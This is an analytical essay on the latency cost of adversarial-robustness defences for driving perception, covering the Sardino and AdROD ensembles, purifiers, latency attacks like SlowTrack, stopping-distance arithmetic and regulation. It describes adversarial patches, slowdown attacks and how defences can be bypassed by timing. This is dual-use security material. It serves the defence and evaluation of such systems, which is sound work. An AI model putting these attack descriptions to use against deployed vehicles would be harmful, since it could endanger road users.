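A clinic that screens photographs of the retina can wait 17 seconds for a diffusion purifier to clean each one, but a moving car can't wait that long. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), a car travels 0.45 m in 15 ms, which is roughly the average time the learned codec CRDR takes. It travels 166 m in 5.52 seconds, the shortest time that Guesmi and Shafique measured for DiffPure. If DiffPure began processing an image of a stop sign 100 m ahead, the car would pass the sign before the purified image was ready.

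Delay adds directly to the distance a car needs to stop. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff*, use the formula

d = v² / (2a) + vL.

Here v is the speed, a is the deceleration and L is the delay between the camera recording an image and the brakes acting. The first term is the braking distance and the second is the distance the car covers before braking starts. The table assumes a deceleration of 7 m/s², which is typical of hard braking on a dry road.

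| Speed | Braking distance | Added by 15 ms | Added by 100 ms | Added by 500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 7.1 m | 0.15 m | 1.0 m | 5.0 m |
| 20 m/s | 28.6 m | 0.30 m | 2.0 m | 10.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 64.3 m | 0.45 m | 3.0 m | 15.0 m |

A short extra distance can matter. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped just in front of an obstacle. If it starts braking 15 ms later, it still needs 0.45 m to stop when it reaches the obstacle, so it hits it at √(2 × 7 × 0.45) = 2.5 m/s, or 9 km/h. With a delay of 100 ms, it hits the obstacle at 23 km/h.

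### Delay that pipelining can hide

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers one every 33.3 ms. Suppose a purifier and a classifier take 25 ms each and run on separate chips. While the classifier works on one frame, the purifier can clean the next, so the system keeps up with the camera. This pipelining preserves throughput, but each label arrives 50 ms after its frame, instead of 25 ms with the classifier alone. A car moving at 30 m/s travels another 0.75 m in that extra time before it can react.

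Even with pipelining, the system can't keep up with the camera if any stage takes longer than 33.3 ms per frame. A purifier that needs 40 ms processes 250 frames in ten seconds, while the camera delivers 300. If the system queues the other 50, the next frame to arrive waits two seconds before the purifier starts on it. Dropping old frames avoids the queue but yields fewer labels per second.

*Beyond Planning (2026)* separates the effect of fewer perception results from the effect of later ones. Its driving simulations reduced the number of results per second, with each result arriving 0.1 seconds late, except in the runs at the full rate of 20 per second, which were without this delay. When the car held each command until the next result, its driving collapsed at five results per second. When a small, fast controller updated the commands between results, the driving score hardly changed.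 A good controller can therefore compensate for a defence that lowers the frame rate, provided each result is delayed only briefly.

Added processing time does not always delay the car's reaction. If the driving software has to wait 60 ms for a laser scan, camera processing can grow from 20 to 50 ms without making the car react later. A system could also start braking as soon as the undefended classifier labels a sign as a stop sign, and use the defence to confirm the label afterwards. That would remove the delay for unaltered stop signs, but it would not help with a stop sign disguised by an attacker, because the undefended classifier's label would give no reason to brake.

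### How much time a car has

Weng and Yun added delays to a driving network in the CARLA driving simulator. With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed at least 91.65% of its routes. At 200 ms, it completed at most 8.35% and collided in 83% to 100% of runs. They put the sharp drop in performance, which they call a "cliff", at about 150 ms, though they had only 12 runs for each setting. At delays of 100 ms or more, the network also issued commands less often, so the results combine the effects of late and infrequent commands.

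*SWIFT (2026)* reports a more gradual decline for a different driving network in the same simulator, on 220 routes. The driving score was 75.62 at a delay of 100 ms, 50.24 at 500 ms and 11.32 at one second. This test also made decisions less frequent as the delay grew. The previous network had almost completely failed at 200 ms, while this one kept two thirds of its 100 ms score at 500 ms. The routes and measures differed, but the gap is wide enough that a manufacturer should measure the deadline on its own system instead of taking one from the literature.

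Image processing gets only part of the available time. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) breaks down a total delay of about 500 ms in a remotely driven vehicle. The camera accounted for an estimated 120 ms and the steering for about 270 ms, and changing the classifier can shorten neither. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) measured an average of 522 ms from perception to decision on a full-size self-driving vehicle. Passing messages between programs took 369 ms of that. Better messaging software cut the total to 290 ms, which shortens the stopping distance by 4.14 m at 64 km/h.

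That saving is about fifteen times the delay that CRDR would add, so an engineer who wants time for a defence may find it outside the classifier. A leaner system has less time to save. Perception in *Beyond Planning* takes about 16 ms of a 50 ms cycle. A defence with an overhead factor of 2 would fit in that cycle, but a factor of 4 would raise perception time to about 64 ms and cause the system to miss every deadline.

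Designers might also free up time for a defence by shrinking the images, but Weng and Yun found that at three quarters of the usual width and height, the car ran more red lights because traffic lights are small. When they used full resolution only near traffic lights, the car ran 15 red lights instead of 42, with the same maximum delay. A system could likewise use a slow defence only in certain places, for instance near junctions marked on a map.

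### Ten signs in one frame

A busy street can put several signs in one frame. Many systems first run a detector over the whole frame to find the signs, then crop each sign and classify the crops one after another. Song, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Sardino*, give the time available for each sign as

(1/x − t_d) / k,

where x is the number of frames per second, t_d is the detection time and k is the number of signs. On their computer, a detector called YOLO processed 82 small frames per second, which suggests a detection time of 12.2 ms. At 30 frames a second, that leaves 21.1 ms for everything else. Ten signs get 2.1 ms each. If the classifier takes 1 ms per sign, the defence can take 1.1 ms per sign, or about 11 ms in total.

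| Defence | Added per sign | Added for ten signs | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.15 ms | 1.5 ms | yes |
| JPEG | 0.74 ms | 7.4 ms | yes |
| A second network, same speed | 1 ms | 10 ms | barely |
| SHIELD's random compression | 3 ms | 30 ms | no |
| CRDR | 15 ms | 150 ms | no |

The times come from different machines, so they are only a rough guide. Processing the ten crops as a batch might leave enough time to run a third network. Batching would probably not speed up CRDR much, because its 15 ms is already an average over 100 images. Cleaning the whole frame once would usually take longer than cleaning the ten crops, because a 1,920 by 1,080 frame has 41 times as many pixels as a 224 by 224 crop.

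### A new ensemble for every frame

Sardino, built by Song and colleagues, uses whatever time is left to run a larger ensemble. It relies on a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of other networks. The hypernetwork turns 256 random numbers into a small traffic-sign classifier in about 0.1 ms. The group's earlier system needed 45 minutes to retrain 20 classifiers. Sardino generates a new set of classifiers for every frame, so an attacker cannot know in advance which networks will classify an image.

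If a large enough share of the networks agree on a label, the system accepts it. Otherwise, it refers the image to a human operator.

A planner sets the number of networks, N, for each frame. A decision tree (a series of yes-or-no rules learned from earlier timings) predicts how long the ensemble would take for each possible N, based on how busy the graphics processor has been over the last 100 ms and how much power it has drawn. The planner then picks the largest N, up to 100, that should meet the deadline.

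Song and colleagues ran Sardino on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for vehicles and robots. At 25 frames a second, with a deadline of 40 ms, each frame took 40.43 ms on average, with deviations of up to about 2 ms. The average was over the deadline, so many frames must have been slightly late. They call the deadline soft, meaning a late result is still useful. For a hard deadline, Sardino's planner would have to target a time a few milliseconds lower and use a smaller ensemble.

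The system was also tested on drives around Singapore, where it processed up to nine objects per frame and averaged 33.0 ms at 30 frames a second. With larger frames of 512 by 512 pixels, detection alone took the full 33 ms. YOLO's benchmark speed at that size is 42 frames per second, or about 24 ms per frame, so the detector was evidently slower in the complete system. The budget for ten signs may be optimistic for the same reason.

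Sardino stopped 96.3% of FGSM examples, 97.5% of Carlini–Wagner examples and 88.2% of adversarial patches (conspicuous stickers that an attacker adds to the scene) when the attacks were computed on a substitute network. Its false alarm rate was about 2%. The patches had fooled the substitute network on only 33.1% of images, so about two thirds of them would have failed against an undefended network too.

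The images counted as "stopped" also include every image that the system referred to the human operator, who Song and colleagues assume never makes a mistake. With ten signs per frame and 30 frames a second, a false alarm rate of 2% would produce six referrals a second on an ordinary street. Nobody could answer even one of them within 33 ms, so the defence rates depend on a fallback that a moving car does not have.

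The defence also depends heavily on keeping the ensemble secret. An attacker with the actual ensemble fooled the system on 52% of images, at a false alarm rate of 1.1%, while attackers with only the hypernetwork did considerably worse. The road tests measured timing and how well the system rejected objects other than traffic signs, such as mailboxes and shop signs, but did not include adversarial examples.

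Constantly changing the networks also makes a system harder to certify, because nobody has tested the ones that classify a given frame. Testing a set of 100 networks on 4,410 images took 7.2 seconds, far too long to repeat for every frame. Accident investigators could still reconstruct the networks afterwards from stored random seeds, which take up only 5.5 MB per hour.

### An ensemble that runs only when triggered

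Sardino protects the classifier, but an attacker can also hide a sign from the detector, so that no crop reaches the classifier. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with Sardino, applies Sardino's idea to the detector.

Detectors are much larger than Sardino's classifiers, and a hypernetwork that generated every weight of a small YOLO model would need 635 million parameters. AdROD's hypernetwork generates only a correction to the original weights W:

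W′ = W + BA.

Using long, thin matrices B and A, which contain far fewer numbers than W, reduces the hypernetwork to about 10 million parameters. Each generated detector receives its own version of the image, with the pixels shuffled within 4-by-4 blocks. Wu and colleagues train the detectors on shuffled but otherwise unaltered images, without adversarial examples.

AdROD has two modes. The continuous mode runs ten generated detectors on every frame. The on-demand mode normally runs only the original detector and tracks each object from frame to frame. An object that leaves the view usually shrinks or slides away gradually, whereas an attacked sign tends to vanish abruptly. If a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames, the system runs generated detectors one after another until they find the object again.

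The table gives overhead factors relative to the undefended detector, calculated from the times that Wu and colleagues measured for each step.

| Generated detectors | Continuous mode | On-demand mode |
|---|---|---|
| none | | 1.03 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| 10 | 13.1 | 13.1 |
| 30 | 36.1 | |

On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the undefended detector processed 66.9 frames per second, or one every 15 ms. The continuous mode processed 5.4 frames per second, or one every 185 ms. A car at 30 m/s travels 5.6 m in that time. Under attack, the on-demand mode had an average overhead factor of 5.08 and processed 13.9 frames per second, or one every 72 ms.

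### What AdROD stops

Wu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the detector misses the object, mislabels it or puts it in the wrong place. In one outdoor test, a camera approached a stop sign with a printed patch. The patch hid the sign from the undefended detector in every frame between 8 and 4 m from the sign. Averaged over the whole approach, the attack succeeded in 2.5% of frames with the defence in continuous mode and 5.8% in on-demand mode. The defence did less well on recordings that an outside organisation made from a vehicle at 20 km/h. One patch succeeded in 75.9% of frames without the defence, 31.0% in continuous mode and 34.5% in on-demand mode.

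An adversarially trained detector did equally well on the objects it was trained for and added no running time. The table gives attack success rates for patches that Wu and colleagues added digitally.

| Attacked object | No defence | JPEG | Adversarial training on stop signs | AdROD, continuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign | 72.8% | 75.1% | 19.0% | 19.5% |
| Person (rectangular patch) | 68.5% | 67.4% | 67.6% | 17.2% |
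| Car (fixed patch) | 91.3% | 89.5% | 61.4% | 24.7% |

AdROD has the advantage of also protecting objects it wasn't trained to defend. JPEG compression gave almost no protection against these large, visible patches, and had an overhead factor of 6.7 because it ran on the Jetson's slow CPU.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who know the hypernetwork but not the random numbers. Stop-sign patches optimised against two generated detectors succeeded in 25.7% of frames. Patches optimised against ten succeeded in 15.3%, less than the 19.5% for a patch made without any knowledge of AdROD. This suggests a weak attack more than a strong defence, because the patches for ten detectors fooled the undefended detector, which was also one of their targets, only 22.2% of the time, compared with 72.8% for the ordinary patch. BaRT and DRIFT looked strong until someone averaged enough gradients over enough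 steps, and an attacker who did the same here might well exceed 25.7%.

### The price of a sensitive trigger

When the ensemble starts only after three missed frames, the third miss comes 0.1 seconds after the first at 20 frames a second, and a car at 40 km/h travels 1.1 m in that time. In the outdoor test, the attack success rate was 5.8% with this setting, 3.3% when the ensemble started after one missed frame, and 7.9% when it started after five. But ordinary detectors often lose an object for a single frame, so with the one-frame setting the ensemble ran at almost every such lapse, and the on-demand mode lost much of its time saving.

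In a driving simulator, Wu and colleagues sent a car towards a patched stop sign at 20 to 40 km/h, with 20 detections a second. Up to 35 km/h, the car never missed the sign in either continuous or on-demand mode. At 40 km/h, it still never missed in continuous mode, but there were rare misses in on-demand mode because the sign was in view for too few frames to establish a track.

Both modes ran much slower than 20 detections a second on the Jetson during an attack. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 5 to 10 a second, the on-demand mode missed more signs at 40 km/h, but the continuous mode still missed none. They describe this as a test of how often detection runs, with the car acting on the latest result. If each result also arrived 185 ms late, the car would do worse.

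The on-demand mode has two gaps that a faster computer would not close. The mode starts only when the system loses an object it had already detected, so it does not start if the patch already works when the sign comes into view. It also switches off and issues a warning if the generated detectors fail to recover the object for long enough. A strong enough patch therefore turns the defence off, and whether the car stops then depends on how it responds to the warning.

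### Why the average misleads

A conditional defence can add little time on average but a lot on the frames where it runs. If AdROD's ensemble ran on 1% of frames and needed all ten detectors each time, the average overhead factor would be 1.15, but the factor on those frames would be 13.1. These slow frames occur together, as the car approaches the attacked sign and has to decide whether to brake. An average over the whole journey does not show this delay, and even the usual measures of tail latency could miss it.

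Wu and colleagues conclude that the on-demand mode meets a 100 ms deadline, taken from a 2018 study of self-driving hardware, because it averages 13.9 frames per second. But by their measurements, only about four generated detectors fit into 100 ms, and detection takes nearly 200 ms if a frame needs all ten. A more effective patch makes the system try more detectors, so an attack on accuracy also slows the system down.

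Other attackers try to slow the system down, often while leaving its labels correct. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys these attacks. Most exploit a step whose running time depends on the image's content. A detector proposes many overlapping boxes and then compares them to remove duplicates, so an image that produces thousands of false boxes takes longer. A tracker matches every new detection with every object it is following, and false objects can remain in its memory for many frames. Other attacks keep a network from stopping early on easy images, which is also a risk for the Efficient Ensemble Defense.

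Slowing one step does not always make the whole system late. Suppose a pipeline normally takes time T, has a deadline D, and spends a fraction f of its time on one step. Gu and colleagues show that slowing this step by a factor A causes a missed deadline only if

A > 1 + (D/T − 1) / f.

If a pipeline takes 60 ms and detection accounts for 15 ms of that, detection's share f is 0.25. With a deadline of 100 ms, detection can take up to 3.7 times as long. AdROD's on-demand mode would meet this deadline with two generated detectors, but under attack it makes detection take 5.08 times as long on average, which would bring the pipeline to 121 ms.

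Researchers disagree about how practical latency attacks are. The survey describes one, SlowTrack, that made a tracker 454 times slower and the whole camera pipeline 28 times slower on average, and caused crashes in about 95% of simulated drives. But an independent test of four attacks on the box-comparison step found that they did not transfer between versions of YOLO. It also concluded that, on a graphics processor, they could not produce enough boxes to exceed even a 100 ms time budget.

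Simple filters do not reliably stop latency attacks either. In one experiment that Gu and colleagues cite, a small device sent difficult images to a remote server. Attackers who planned for the preprocessing defeated all twelve methods tested, including JPEG compression and median filtering, and made the device send at least 99.8% of the attacked images to the server.

### Fixed limits and what happens when time runs out

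The most direct protection is a fixed limit on the work done per frame. An ensemble could limit how many members it runs, and a detector could limit how many boxes it processes. Gu and colleagues point out that the box limit has to apply before the slow step, in which the boxes are compared. A common setting in YOLO software limits only the boxes that come out of this step, so it doesn't shorten the comparison.

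TrackShield, a defence in the survey, limits how many objects enter a tracker's matching step. Under the SlowTrack attack, it cut tracking time from 140 to 6 ms and the share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline from 100% to 0.7%, but it did not restore the tracker's accuracy. A limit can also discard real objects on a crowded street, so its designers have to choose between late results and discarded objects.

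A fixed number of operations can still take varying amounts of time, because memory access and other programs affect a graphics processor's speed. Engineers of safety-critical systems therefore try to establish a worst-case execution time, an upper bound that holds for every permitted input. The longest time seen in testing is not such a bound, and Gu and colleagues warn in particular against deriving one from ordinary images when an attacker can choose the input.

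The system also needs a rule for results that are not ready in time. The simplest is to use the undefended label, but this lets an attacker bypass the defence by slowing it down. Keeping the previous frame's label works for a frame or two. Other sources of information may help for longer. A map may show a stop sign at the junction, and radar or a laser scanner can detect a parked lorry, though neither can read a temporary speed limit. These sensors have their own weaknesses, and the survey includes attacks that slow down laser-scan processing.

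If nothing else resolves the doubt, the car can slow down or stop. This may prevent a collision, but it also lets an attacker halt cars with a sticker. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous too, so a false alarm could cause a crash. Feature squeezing's false alarm rate of 8.33%, or even Sardino's 2%, would be unacceptable if every alarm triggered a stop.

Requiring several alarms in a row before the car responds reduces the number of false responses. If 2% of frames raised a false alarm independently, three in a row would occur about once every 70 minutes at 30 frames a second, compared with a single false alarm every 1.7 seconds. In practice they would be more frequent because consecutive frames look alike, so a mailbox that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. Waiting for the third alarm also adds 67 ms, during which a car moving at 30 m/s travels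 2 m. A gradual response, such as easing off the accelerator at the first alarm and braking only if the alarms continue, would reduce the harm from a mistake.

### What the standards and the law require

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification on AI safety in road vehicles, in December 2024. Manufacturers that follow it derive safety requirements for a vehicle's AI components and collect evidence that the components meet them. The specification sets no general latency limit or minimum robust accuracy, so a manufacturer has to derive both from the hazards of its own vehicle.

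Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate, and it allows them to achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans. Providers must state their system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article gives no figure for latency or robust accuracy.

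The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle-approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly. The European Commission must still take the Act's requirements into account when it adds rules on AI safety components to the vehicle-approval rules. Article 15 does apply directly to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as safety components in road traffic management. As adopted in 2024, the Act also covers AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, so a retina classifier could fall under Article 15.

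These duties are not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.
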